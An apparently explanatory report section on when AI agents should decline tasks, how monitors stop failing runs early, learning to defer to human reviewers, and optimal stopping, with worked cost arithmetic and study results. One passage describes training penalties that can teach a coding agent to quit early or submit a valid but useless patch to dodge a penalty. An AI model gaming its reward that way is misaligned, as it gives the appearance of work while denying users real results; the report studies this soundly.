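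Coverage also counts every task equally, so an agent can score well by doing only easy work. Imagine 90 password resets worth $5 each and ten fraud investigations worth $500 each. An agent that accepts only the resets has 90% coverage and perhaps 1% risk, but it misses 92% of the total value. Basing the threshold on each task's value avoids this. If solving a fraud case gains $500, failing loses $100 and declining gains nothing, the agent should accept any case with more than a one-in-six chance of success.

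Finally, a low average risk can hide a high risk for some users. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) tested this on multiple-choice questions grouped by subject and difficulty. After a moderate change in the mix of groups, risk exceeded the limit set by a standard guarantee in up to 47% of trials. Setting a separate threshold for each group eliminated the observed violations for two of three models on ARC-Challenge, but reduced coverage by 22 to 37 percentage points.

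Separate thresholds give each group the same protection from errors, but they can make access less equal. If an agent's confidence poorly predicts its success on requests in a less common language, the agent may have to decline nearly all of them to meet the same risk limit, including many it would have handled correctly. A company that reports only selective risk would miss this problem, so it also needs to measure coverage for each group.

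## Can failing runs be stopped early without losing successful ones?

A monitor can check a run every few steps and stop it if it seems bound to fail. Stopping a run partway through relies on more evidence than declining the task at the start. In tests on small agents, such monitors have saved up to 60% of the computation while letting about 90% of successful runs finish. Using the saved computation to solve more tasks has been much harder, because most monitors are better at detecting hard tasks than failing attempts.

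### Why false aborts add up

A monitor can err by stopping a run that would have succeeded (a false abort) or by letting a run that will fail continue, which wastes the rest of its computation. Lin and colleagues call the second error a "false continue".

Each extra check gives a monitor another chance to stop a run that would have succeeded. Suppose a monitor checks a run ten times, and each check spares 99% of the runs that would succeed. If the checks' errors are independent, a successful run survives all ten with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. If all ten checks wrongly flag the same runs, 99% survive. An engineer therefore can't tell from each check's error rate alone how many successful runs the monitor will lose, and has to measure survival over whole runs.

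### Sharing an allowance across several checks

Ruan and colleagues built a monitor that limits false aborts over the whole run. They tested it with three small language models in WebShop and TextCraft, a text game about crafting items from recipes, using 800 runs for each combination of model and game. The monitor can stop a run after any of the first six rounds. They set it up as follows:

1. For each round, they train a probe on the model's activations at the end of its latest action. The probe gives a failure score to every run still in progress.
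2. They give each round a budget, which is the share of successful runs that its check must let through, such as 98%. Using past successful runs, they find the lowest threshold that meets this budget with 95% confidence.
3. They try six possible budgets for each of the six rounds, or 46,656 combinations, on a separate set of tasks. Among the combinations that keep enough successful runs, with a margin of two percentage points, they pick the one that saves the most tokens. If none qualifies, the monitor never stops a run.
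4. They test the chosen thresholds on the remaining 60% of tasks.

The table shows the share of tokens saved when the target was to keep 90% of successful runs.

| Environment and model | Best single check | Checks over six rounds |
|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.1% | 60.2% |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 22.0% | 34.7% |
| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 29.9% | 47.3% |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.2% | 35.9% |
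| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 2.8% | 24.7% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 8.3% | 54.9% |

An earlier check can save more computation but is based on less evidence. For Qwen3-1.7B in WebShop, the probe's AUROC was 0.59 after the first round and 0.90 after the third. Searching over per-round budgets allows stricter monitoring in the rounds where the probe works. When every round had the same budget, the savings never exceeded 8.3%.

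These results are averages over 20 random divisions of the tasks, and in some divisions the monitor lost more successful runs than intended. Guaranteeing with 95% confidence that the monitor keeps at least 98% of successful runs requires at least 149 new successful runs, by the calculation given earlier for accepted tasks. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time would need about 750 runs to produce that many.

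The monitor must also save at least as much compute as the labeled runs used. If those runs used as much as 800 ordinary runs and the monitor saves half the compute of each later run, it breaks even after 1,600 runs. If it saves 5%, it breaks even after 16,000. Savings can be that small when successes are scarce. In ALFWorld, where Qwen3-1.7B succeeded in 106 of 477 runs, the monitor saved 2 to 4%.

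### StopLoss: a monitor that reads only text

For agents whose activations aren't available, *StopLoss* trains a monitor that reads the text of a coding run. Every three steps, starting at step 5, the monitor uses the step number and the three latest actions with their results to estimate the chance of failure. Its training data came from runs on 4,867 tasks, with each run labeled by whether its final patch passed the tests. The main version averages the scores of five copies of a 7-billion-parameter model.

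As with the conformal alarms described earlier, the researchers used only the highest score from each past successful run. They set the threshold to stop at most 5% of these runs.

| Benchmark and agent | Change in cost per solved task | Successful runs kept | Failing runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | −4.5% | 99.0% | 5.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.2% | 100% | 0% |
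| SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | −24.2% | 72.2% | 43.5% |
| SWE-bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −30.6% | 91.6% | 19.8% |

With GPT-5.6 Luna, the same threshold stopped 1.0% of successful runs on Verified and 27.8% on Pro, although the monitor ranked runs about equally well on both. Most of the increase probably came from successful runs on Pro looking more like failures to the monitor. *StopLoss* suggests that longer runs on Pro gave the monitor more chances to raise a false alarm, but the median successful run had 16 steps on Pro and 13 on Verified, which adds only one check.

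A monitor can also cost more than it saves. The 425 Luna runs on Verified cost $28.44 in total. The checks by the small monitor cost $0.44, while using GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor cost $33.20. If a monitor avoids a share *g* of the running cost, costs a share *m* itself and loses a share *r* of successful runs, the cost per solved task falls only when

*g* > *m* + *r*.

Claude Opus 5 was the best predictor in the study. Using it to stop Sonnet's Verified runs early saved 16% of the running cost and lost 4% of the successes. But its checks cost 45% as much as the original runs, so the cost per solved task rose by 35%.

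### When stopping helps only the bill

Cost per solved task can make early stopping look better than it is. On Verified with Luna, the 4.5% reduction amounts to about $1.55 over all 425 runs, and the monitor lost three working fixes. Stopping is therefore worthwhile only if a working fix is worth less than about 50 cents.

On Pro with Luna, the cost per solved task fell by 24%, but the number of solved tasks fell from 144 to 104. A company with enough similar bugs could spend the savings on others and fix more in total for the same money, but that wouldn't help if it needed these particular bugs fixed.

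### An alarm with an adjustable setting

How long a monitor should wait for evidence depends on its use. A customer service team may want an alarm while the customer is still in the conversation, even if some alarms are false. *When Evidence is Sparse* (Baidya, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents an adjustable alarm. Users can change the balance between accuracy and earliness at any time by setting a number *α* between 0 and 1.

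Three language models rated how relevant each turn in a failed run was to the failure. Across five datasets of conversations and agent runs, only 5 to 11% of turns were highly relevant, and the first of these came, on average, 59 to 84% of the way through. An alarm that sounds much earlier often has to rely on weak evidence.

Their predictor combines two signals, both learned from final outcomes alone. One is the chance of failure given everything so far, and the other comes from a network that learns to pick out the few turns that matter. A second model, α-STOP, uses these signals to decide after each turn whether to raise the alarm or wait. Its training maximizes

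*α* × accuracy − (1 − *α*) × delay

for many values of *α*, with *α* as one of the model's inputs. A higher value generally makes it wait longer. The earlier methods in the comparison needed new training or fitting for each balance.

At its most accurate setting, α-STOP correctly judged 79% of runs in AppWorld and 94% in ALFWorld. The best large language model asked to estimate the chance of failure scored 79% and 97%, but α-STOP offered better trade-offs between accuracy and how early it decided on all five datasets. Each α-STOP decision also cost less than a thousandth as much as asking GPT-5.2.

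The value of *α* doesn't directly control false aborts, because the training weights false alarms and missed failures equally. A team that has to keep 95% of its successful runs would still need to test each value of *α* on past successes.

### When a restart beats continuing

Stopping a run early can raise the success rate if the saved computation goes to a second attempt. Restarting makes sense when a new run on the remaining budget is more likely to succeed than the current one.

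*Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 147,002 recorded coding runs. In the main comparison, each task had a budget of 75,000 tokens. A simple statistical model scored every run after 20,000 tokens, and the lower-scoring half started again with the remaining 55,000. The researchers simulated each restart with another recorded attempt at the same task.

| Agent software and model | Solved by continuing | Solved with restarts |
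|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder | 46.2% | 41.5% |
| SWE-agent, Qwen3.5 | 28.7% | 20.7% |
| OpenHands, Qwen3.5 | 27.2% | 20.2% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.1% | 35.8% |

Continuing a run solved more tasks with fewer tokens than restarting it in 216 of the 224 combinations of agent, budget and threshold. After 20,000 tokens, the AUROC for distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task was about 0.50, which is chance level. A small language model trained to compare such attempts did no better. Restarting therefore replaced an attempt with one that was no more likely to succeed and had less budget left.

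Some attempts go wrong early, even if monitors that use little compute can't detect it. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) resumed a coding agent from many points in each of 47 failed runs and counted how often it succeeded. In one run on the plotting library Matplotlib, the agent succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations from just before step 6 and in none of 32 from just after it. At that step, it ran an ordinary file search and turned to the wrong part of the code. In 35 of the 47 runs, the largest drop in the chance of success came at or before the agent's first edit.

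Shen and colleagues calculated that restarting as soon as a new run was at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed than the current one would raise success from 44% to 57% on the affected tasks. This assumes that the monitor never restarts a run that is going to succeed. They then restarted from points in 30 of the failed runs, and these restarts succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing. Restarting where a language-model judge flagged the first mistake would have lowered success by 3 to 8 percentage points. The newest judges also flagged a "mistake" in eight of ten successful runs.

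Measuring these chances took about 330 continuations per failed run, which is too many for the method to save computation in practice. The result instead shows the gain that could come from a much better monitor. That gain would also be limited to some tasks. Of the 150 tasks in the study, the agent solved 77 in all eight original attempts and 28 in none, so restarting would add little on those 105 tasks.

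### Keeping the work from a stopped run

A restarted run is more likely to succeed if it can use the old run's work. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter monitor that reads the bug report and the last eight steps of a run. They trained it on final outcomes and on how many of the required tests the unfinished patch passed at each stage. When the monitor raises an alarm, the same agent starts again without the old conversation but can inspect, apply or ignore the old code edits.

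Across 500 runs by Qwen3.6-27B, the monitor stopped 114 runs that would have failed and 80 that would have succeeded. Its threshold was meant to stop no more than 25% of successful runs.

| Policy | Failures rescued | Successes lost | Tasks solved | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | n/a | n/a | 66.6% | n/a |
| Restart from scratch | 23 | 22 | 66.8% | 18.2% |
| Restart with the old edits available | 33 | 7 | 71.8% | 43.8% |

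Restarting from scratch gained almost nothing, even though both kinds of restart received a fresh budget of steps, unlike those in the study by Srinivasan and colleagues. Keeping the old edits helped mainly by protecting runs that the monitor should not have interrupted.

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, give a condition that explains the difference. Suppose an agent fails a share *p* of its tasks, and an intervention rescues a share *r* of the failures and ruins a share *d* of the successes. The success rate rises only if

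*p* > *d* / (*r* + *d*).

Restarting from scratch turned 14% of all failures into successes and 7% of all successes into failures, so it could help only an agent that fails more than 32% of its tasks. Qwen was just above that threshold, failing 33%. The threshold drops to about 10% when the old edits are available.

Even an accurate monitor can cause runs to fail that would have succeeded. Vasudev and colleagues trained a monitor with an AUROC of 0.94 and used it to undo an agent's latest action whenever it predicted failure. On HotpotQA, the success rate of one model, MiniMax-M2.1, fell from 64% to 38% because the interruptions derailed runs that had been going well.

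If the aim is only to save money, Wang and colleagues recommend a stricter threshold and no restart. With a target of 5% false aborts, the monitor saved 15 to 20% of tokens across four models, although it was trained on runs by only one of them. A rule based only on the number of steps saved 10 to 12%, so more than half of the monitor's saving came from stopping long runs.

### How stopping can work against hard tasks

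A monitor that mostly detects difficulty will stop runs on hard tasks most often. In two of the four settings that Srinivasan and colleagues studied, restarts chosen by the monitor solved up to 2 percentage points more tasks than restarts chosen at random. Nearly all of this gain came from letting runs on easier tasks continue, since runs on hard tasks were less likely to succeed and restarting them sacrificed fewer successes.

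A monitor can stay within an overall limit on false aborts and still stop many runs that would have succeeded on hard tasks. Suppose an agent would succeed on 90 easy tasks and 10 hard ones, and the monitor stops it on five of the hard ones and none of the easy ones. The monitor keeps 95% of successful runs overall but only half of those on hard tasks, which may be the tasks people most wanted the agent for.

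Stopping a run that would have succeeded can do more harm during training, because it changes what the agent learns. *ESPO* (2026), a method that cuts off failing attempts while a model learns to reason, stopped 2.7% of attempts that could have reached a correct answer. Losing one success matters little when seven of eight attempts at an easy problem succeed, but if the monitor stops the only one of eight that would have solved a hard problem, all eight count as failures and GRPO has no better attempt to reinforce.

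The monitor's errors can also become false rewards. *Divergent Paths* (2026) simulated GRPO training in which each stopped attempt received its predicted outcome as its reward. One setting saved 47.5% of the computation, but about 16% of the predictions were wrong.

Penalizing long runs can teach an agent to give up even when no monitor stops it. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) points out that a coding agent that exits after two turns receives almost no penalty, so it can score better than one that works honestly for a hundred turns and fails. The paper's training scheme gives −1 to runs that end in a malformed command or a cut-off reply, so those exits score worse than an honest failure. An agent that quickly submitted a valid but useless patch would still avoid the −1.

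## When should an agent hand a task to a person?

When a monitor stops a failing run, a person often has to finish the task. An agent can also ask a person to decide before it starts or at any point during the work. Asking takes up the person's time, and people make mistakes too. Handing over the task is worthwhile only when the person's expected advantage over the agent is large enough to justify the time.

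### Working out the threshold

Suppose a mistake costs $100 and a review costs $10. If the reviewer never makes mistakes, Chow's rule applies with the $10 review fee as the cost of declining. The agent should then act without review only when its probability *p* of being right is above 1 − 10/100 = 0.90.

Now suppose the reviewer is right only 95% of the time. Asking then costs $10 for the review plus an expected $5 for the reviewer's mistakes, while acting costs (1 − *p*) × $100 on average. Acting is cheaper when

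(1 − *p*) × 100 < 10 + 5, or *p* > 0.85.

In general, if a mistake costs *L*, a review costs *c* and the person is right with probability *h*, the agent should act when

*p* > *h* − *c*/*L*.

The person's accuracy varies from case to case, so the threshold does too. Suppose an agent is 60% sure of a smudged amount on an invoice, and the reviewer would read it correctly 65% of the time. Asking would prevent only $5 of expected losses, so the agent shouldn't spend $10 to ask. On another invoice, the agent is 80% sure which department should pay, but the reviewer knows the company and would be right 99% of the time. Asking would prevent $19 of expected losses, so the agent should ask, even though it is more sure of the department than it was of the smudged amount.

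*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) gives the same condition for systems that pay experts for answers. A query is worthwhile when it reduces the expected loss by more than the expert's fee. Lin and colleagues extend the point to unfinished runs. Two runs can be equally likely to fail even when a person could save only one of them, by answering a quick question.

### Where models set their own threshold

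DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested when language models hand decisions over. In four main tasks based on records of real human decisions, the models had to predict whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two movies a user would rate higher.

Each prompt included a hint and its accuracy, for example that 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700 got their loans. The model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person. For each of eight models, the researchers fitted a line to these choices to find the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time.

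| Model | Implied threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% |

According to the fitted line, a model with a threshold over 100% would escalate most decisions even if it were certain to be right. Larger models did not consistently have higher or lower thresholds than smaller ones from the same family.

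These prompts didn't mention costs, so none of the thresholds was wrong in itself. GPT-5-mini's would be right if a mistake cost about twice as much as a review, and GPT-5-nano's if it cost about 11 times as much. But a company that switched from one model to the other without stating its costs could give its reviewers far more or far less work.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also removed the hint and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. The average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while real accuracy was between 75% and 80%. These estimates didn't explain the thresholds. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest estimate but was one of the two most cautious models. The inference assumes that models escalate for the same reasons with and without a hint, which may not be true.

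An agent can therefore have a poor threshold, a poor estimate of its chances of success, or both. Overconfidence has the same effect as lowering the threshold. If an agent overstates its chances by 15 percentage points and uses a threshold of 90%, it will act whenever its real chance is above 75%.

In a further test, the researchers told two models that a mistake was four times as bad as escalating, which makes 75% the right threshold. The table shows how often each model's choice matched that threshold.

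| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen improved only when it was given both the costs and time to reason about them. With reasoning alone, it made more accurate predictions but escalated less.

Training worked better than prompting. The researchers trained Qwen on written calculations that used the accuracy in the hint to get the error rate, multiplied it by the cost ratio and compared the result with the cost of escalating. After training, Qwen made almost every decision correctly, even on the movie task, which was not in its training.

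But the hint had given the model its chance of success, which an agent usually has to estimate. Without the hint, the trained model's choices were right about 84% of the time across all cost ratios, but only 48 to 68% of the time when a mistake cost four times as much as escalating. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but it hadn't learned to estimate its accuracy and used made-up figures, usually between 75% and 85%.

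### Learning to defer

*Act or Escalate?* treats the recorded human decision as the right answer, so its reviewer never makes a mistake. *Learning to defer*, which Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced in *Predict Responsibly*, accounts for a real person's strengths and weaknesses. A model either makes a prediction or passes the case to a person. Training scores the whole system by counting the model's errors on the cases it keeps and the person's errors on the cases it passes on. This requires records of the person's past decisions, but not of how the person reached them.

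Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that often misses melanomas without pigment. A rule based only on the model's confidence would send these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor misses them even more often, the model should keep them. They prove that the older approach, which sets a fixed penalty for declining, is equivalent to assuming that the person does equally well on every case.

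Training the model and the handover rule together also lets the model specialize. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, describe a simple model that can't fit two groups of cases at once. If an expert already handles the larger group well, the model should learn the smaller group and hand the rest to the expert, even though it then performs worse on its own. Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, analyze the benefit of this specialization mathematically.

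In 200 simulated problems of this kind, specializing made the system 6.4 percentage points more accurate, on average, than training one model for the task and another to predict the expert's accuracy. The gain appeared only when the model was trained to ignore the cases the expert got right. Otherwise, both approaches did equally well.

Companies that use a commercial language model usually can't retrain it this way. They can still estimate the agent's and the person's chances of success separately and compare them. Mozannar and Sontag show that this leads to the best rule with enough data. With little data, it can do much worse than joint training. In a test with 2,000 training images and a simulated expert, the jointly trained system was 70.1% accurate, compared with 62.3% for separate training.

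### How a reasonable objective can produce the wrong rule

If all mistakes are equally bad and asking the person has no downside, the best system hands over a task when the person is at least as likely to be right as the system's most likely answer, and otherwise gives that answer. Training can't minimize the number of mistakes directly, because a tiny change to the model usually leaves that number unchanged and so doesn't show which way to adjust the model. Researchers therefore minimize a quantity that changes gradually with the model, but this can lead to a different rule for when to hand over.

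One natural choice is the mixture-of-experts objective. It weights the model's loss by the probability that the model keeps the case and the person's loss by the probability that the model hands it over, then adds the two. The problem is that it measures the model's loss on a logarithmic scale and the person's by error rate.

Suppose one answer has an 80% chance of being right and the only alternative has 20%. Even a perfectly trained model will be wrong 20% of the time, and its average logarithmic loss will be 0.50. A person's loss is their error rate, so someone who is wrong 40% of the time has a loss of 0.40. The objective therefore favors handing the case to a person who makes twice as many mistakes as the model. More data can't correct this, because the model's loss is already as low as it can be.

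Mozannar and Sontag saw the opposite error in an experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. As the model fitted its training images more closely, its loss on them approached zero while the simulated expert's loss stayed the same, so the model learned never to defer to the expert.

One method treats deferral as an extra class. The model has ten outputs for the categories and an eleventh for "defer", and it chooses the option with the largest output. Training on an image raises the output for the correct category, and also raises "defer" if the expert labeled that image correctly. With enough data, the outputs become proportional to the chance of each category and the expert's chance of being right. For example, suppose there are only two possible answers, with an 80% and a 20% chance of being correct. If the expert is right 60% of the time, the outputs are in the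 ratio 80 : 20 : 60, so the model answers. If the expert is right 90% of the time, the ratio is 80 : 20 : 90, so the model defers.

Mozannar and Sontag also tested the method with labels from real people. They simulated an average annotator by drawing from about 50 people's labels for each image, and this annotator was right 95.2% of the time. The combined system was right 96.3% of the time and had the model label 52% of the images. A second system, which compared separate confidence estimates, was right 95.1% of the time, no better than the annotator alone, but had the model label 79% of the images. A company might prefer the second system if it valued the saved labor more than about one extra correct label per hundred images.

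*Who Should Predict?* (2023) shows that properly learning even simple linear rules for deferring to a person is computationally hard, and that earlier methods fail at it. It proposes an exact algorithm and a new training objective, both of which did better than earlier methods in its experiments.

Handing cases to a fair reviewer also doesn't guarantee fair results. Mozannar and Sontag trained a classifier to detect hateful and offensive tweets. It wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English more often than other tweets, by 23 percentage points. The gap was 3 points for a simulated reviewer, but 45 points when a system chose between the two by comparing their confidence. A company therefore has to test the combined system, even if it has already tested both parts.

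### Choosing among several reviewers

When several people are available, the system also has to choose whom to ask. The extra-class method can do this by giving each person a separate output. However, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *When More Experts Hurt* that adding experts could make the whole system less accurate.

This happens because all the outputs must add up to 100%. Suppose the correct category has a 90% chance and its only rival has 10%. With one reviewer who is right 80% of the time, the model's outputs for the two categories are 50% and 6%. With ten such reviewers, they are 10% and 1%. The smaller gap makes it harder for the model to learn the correct category. In a test on photographs, Liu and colleagues added simulated dog experts, each best at five different breeds. The system's accuracy fell even though the experts' combined knowledge had grown.

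Their solution credits only one expert per training example, the one the model rates highest among those who were right. In *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and Ng (2026) argue that such fixes still leave training problems, and they instead score each expert independently of the categories. In their comparison, only this method remained stable as the number of experts grew. It also still used specialists who were needed only rarely.

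### Handing over partway through a run

During a long task, the agent can also hand the task over later. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (2021) presents a system that compares handing over now with waiting one more step. The system accounts for how the agent's actions will affect later decisions.

Suppose again that failure costs $100, asking costs $10, and a person who takes over now would succeed 95% of the time. Asking now costs $15 on average. The agent could instead try the last step itself, with a 70% chance of success, and ask for help only if it sees that the step has failed.

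| If the step fails | Person's chance of success afterward | Expected cost of trying first |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can undo it | 95% | 30% × $15 = $4.50 |
| It destroys data | 40% | 30% × $70 = $21 |

The agent should try the reversible step and ask before the irreversible one, although it is equally confident in both.

*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii et al., 2026) tested deferral at individual steps, with a larger language model in place of a person. A small model proposed each action, and the system handed the step to the larger model if the action's average token probability fell below a threshold. The researchers set the threshold to produce about five handovers per run.

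In ALFWorld, the simulated household, Qwen3-80B completed 68.3% of its tasks alone and 80.8% with help from GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 completed 78.3% alone. When the two worked together, GPT-5.2 decided about 15% of the steps, and the 400 runs cost about $16, compared with about $45 for GPT-5.2 alone. In the grid world MiniGrid, the pair completed 95.0% of tasks, compared with 85.5% for Qwen alone and 99.0% for GPT-5.2 alone.

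Much of the gain in ALFWorld came from having a stronger model take some of the steps, regardless of which ones. Handing over steps at random raised success to 77.0%, and choosing them by uncertainty added only about 4 points. Handovers based on uncertainty also tended to come late in a run. Piatrashyn and colleagues explain that the small model became less certain as a failing run got worse.

Lin and colleagues point out that an uncertainty signal has to arrive while recovery is still possible. Late help can still work in ALFWorld, where an agent can often retrace its steps. It would be less useful after an agent had sent the wrong email. Five handovers per run would also take much more work with a person, who would have to read what the agent had done before each decision.

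### What requests do to reviewers

The threshold *h* − *c*/*L* treats the reviewer's accuracy and the cost of asking as fixed. In practice, each request can lengthen the queue and tire the reviewer, which raises the cost and lowers the accuracy.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) counts the delay from the review queue as part of the cost of asking a person. Suppose a mistake costs $100, a review costs $10, each waiting case costs $1 per round, and reviewers have a 50% chance of finishing one case in each round. If no more cases arrive, adding a case to an empty queue costs another $2 in delay, so the agent should act without review when it is more than 88% confident. If nine cases are already waiting, the delay costs $20 and the threshold falls to 70%. When reviewers are busy, the agent should therefore make more decisions itself and accept more mistakes.

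The agent also has to learn how reliable it is, but it finds out whether an answer was right only when someone reviews it. If it becomes too confident about one kind of question, it stops asking for reviews, and nobody corrects it. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by having the agent use a deliberately low estimate of its accuracy until it has enough reviews. At worst, the extra loss from learning grows roughly with the square root of the number of questions, so the average per question shrinks over time.

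On medical exam questions, accounting for the queue made no difference when reviewers could clear each case before the next arrived, but was essential for keeping costs low when they couldn't. The method assumes that reviewers are always right, however long the queue gets.

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues drop that assumption in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026). Their simulated reviewers improve as they warm up, then get worse as they tire. In one example, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and falls toward 70%. With the same $10 and $100 costs, and no queue, the agent's threshold would start at 80%, rise to 90% and fall toward 60%. Keeping the threshold at 90% all day would send a tired reviewer many cases that the agent would have handled better.

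Zhang and colleagues' system counts how many cases the person has handled. On four sets of images, it was more accurate than earlier methods whatever share of the cases the person handled. This advantage depends on real reviewers tiring in roughly the same way as the simulated ones. As evidence that fatigue matters, they cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day instead of the usual 50, though one case isn't enough to tell how much the workload contributed.

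Medical images are a common test for learning to defer, but much of the evidence relies on simulated doctors. Mozannar and Sontag used simulated experts for chest X-rays, and Zhang and colleagues did the same for slides of colon tissue. The *READY* study of patient records, described earlier, also assumed a level of accuracy for its clinicians. These experiments can show which handover rule suits a reviewer with known abilities, but not how accurate busy clinicians would be on the cases an agent sends them, which may be harder than their usual work.

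Some reviewers may also approve an agent's answer without checking it. If a reviewer properly checks a share *k* of the cases and approves the rest unread, asking raises the chance of success by only *k*(*h* − *p*). If the reviewer checks half the cases and is right on 95% of those, and every request still costs $10, asking is worthwhile only when the agent's confidence is below 75%, not 85%. If unread approvals take no time, the threshold stays at 85%, but asking raises the chance of success by only half as much as the company expects.

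Reviewers who approve answers without reading them can also mislead a system that learns from reviews. The system counts each approval as evidence that the agent was right, so its estimate of the agent's accuracy rises and the agent asks for review less often. A company can check whether reviewers are reading the answers by occasionally sending them some that it knows are wrong and counting how many they approve.

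## When is it rational to quit, continue or ask for help?

The handover threshold in the previous section applies to a single decision, whether to act or ask now. An agent on a long task faces that decision after every step, and the best choice depends partly on the choices it will have later. Mathematicians call this an *optimal stopping* problem. The theory gives an exact answer if the agent knows its chances of success, the resources each option uses and the value of the task, but an overconfident agent can lose most of the benefit.

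### Wald's sequential test

In 1945, the statistician Abraham Wald published a way to test a hypothesis without fixing the number of observations in advance. For example, an inspector deciding whether to accept a large batch of parts checks one part at a time and updates the odds that the batch is bad. The inspector rejects the batch if the odds rise above an upper limit and accepts it if they fall below a lower one. Between the limits, it is worth checking another part. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

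*CASE* (Du, Liu et al., 2026) applies this idea to agents that answer multiple-choice questions about long videos. The possible answers are the hypotheses, and each search of the video is an observation. Before each new search, a small statistical model compares answering now with stopping at the best later point, taking into account both wrong answers and computation. On the Video-MME benchmark, this reduced token use by 54%, while accuracy rose by 0.7 percentage points.

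Early stopping probably didn't cause that rise, because the method also forces the model to pick one of the listed answers. When Du and colleagues added the same requirement to full-length searches, stopping early lowered accuracy by 1.9 points.

### Choosing again after every step

After *k* failed steps, an agent can quit, ask for help, or pay for one more step and then choose again. The value of its position is the best of the three:

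*V*ₖ = max{0, *A*, −*c* + *s*ₖ*R* + (1 − *s*ₖ)*V*ₖ₊₁}.

Quitting is worth 0 and asking for help is worth *A*. Taking another step subtracts *c* from the agent's payoff and succeeds with probability *s*ₖ. If the step succeeds, the agent receives the reward *R*. If it fails, the agent is left with *V*ₖ₊₁, the value of its position after one more failure. One can solve the formula by working backward from a point where continuing is clearly not worthwhile.

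Suppose an agent gains 10 points for solving a task and loses 1 point for each step. The agent has a 60% chance of being able to solve the task, and if it can, each step has a 30% chance of succeeding. Every failure is evidence that the agent can't solve it. Before the first step, the chance that the agent can solve the task but the step fails is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and the chance that it can't solve the task is 0.4. After one failure, the agent should therefore put the chance that it can solve the task at 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.4), or about 51%.

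| Failed steps so far | Chance the task is solvable | Expected profit from one more step | Value of one more step, then asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 3.26 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 3.08 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 2.89 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 2.71 |
| 4 | 0.26 | −0.21 | 2.56 |

An agent working alone should quit after four failures, because a fifth step would have a negative expected value. Following this rule has an expected value of 1.44. The agent succeeds 46% of the time and takes about three steps.

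Suppose the agent can also ask a helper who succeeds 80% of the time, whether or not the agent could have solved the task, and that asking subtracts 5 from the result. Asking is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 5 = 3, so quitting is never the best choice. After one failure, trying once more and asking if that fails is worth 3.08, slightly more than asking immediately. After two failures, the same plan is worth only 2.89, so the agent should ask. Without the helper, it would have tried twice more. The helper makes further attempts less attractive because a successful attempt now gains only 7, the value of finishing the task (10) minus the value of asking (3).

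*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies a similar problem, in which an agent searches old records for a detail it needs that may not be there. Unlike in the example, the person it could ask may be busy, and the agent can do other parts of the task while it waits for an answer. An agent with other work to do can therefore be better off asking earlier.

When several agents send questions to one person, the best question to answer next depends on all the questions waiting. Wang and colleagues prove that no score calculated for each agent separately always gives the right order. Their method instead estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In simulations with three or four tasks, its average loss was 18 to 31% lower than that of three common rules for when to ask.

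### When looking one step ahead is enough

In the example, the agent only has to compare stopping now with taking one more step. This works because each failure makes the next step less likely to succeed, while the costs and the value of asking for help stay the same, so once a step isn't worth taking, no later step will be either.

An agent that looks only one step ahead can quit too early when a step is useful only because of later steps. Suppose a task takes three steps that cost $1 each, with a 60% chance of earning $10 at the end. The first step earns nothing by itself, so the agent would quit and miss an expected profit of $3.

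The same mistake can make an agent undervalue information. Suppose the agent in the main example could run a diagnostic before its first step to find out whether it can solve the task. If it can, it should work until it succeeds, which is worth 10 − 1/0.3 = 6.67 on average. If it can't, it should ask immediately, which is worth 3. The average is 0.6 × 6.67 + 0.4 × 3 = 5.2, compared with 3.32 for the best policy without the diagnostic. The diagnostic is therefore worth 1.88, even though it completes none of the task. It would be worth nothing if the agent would do the same thing whatever the result.

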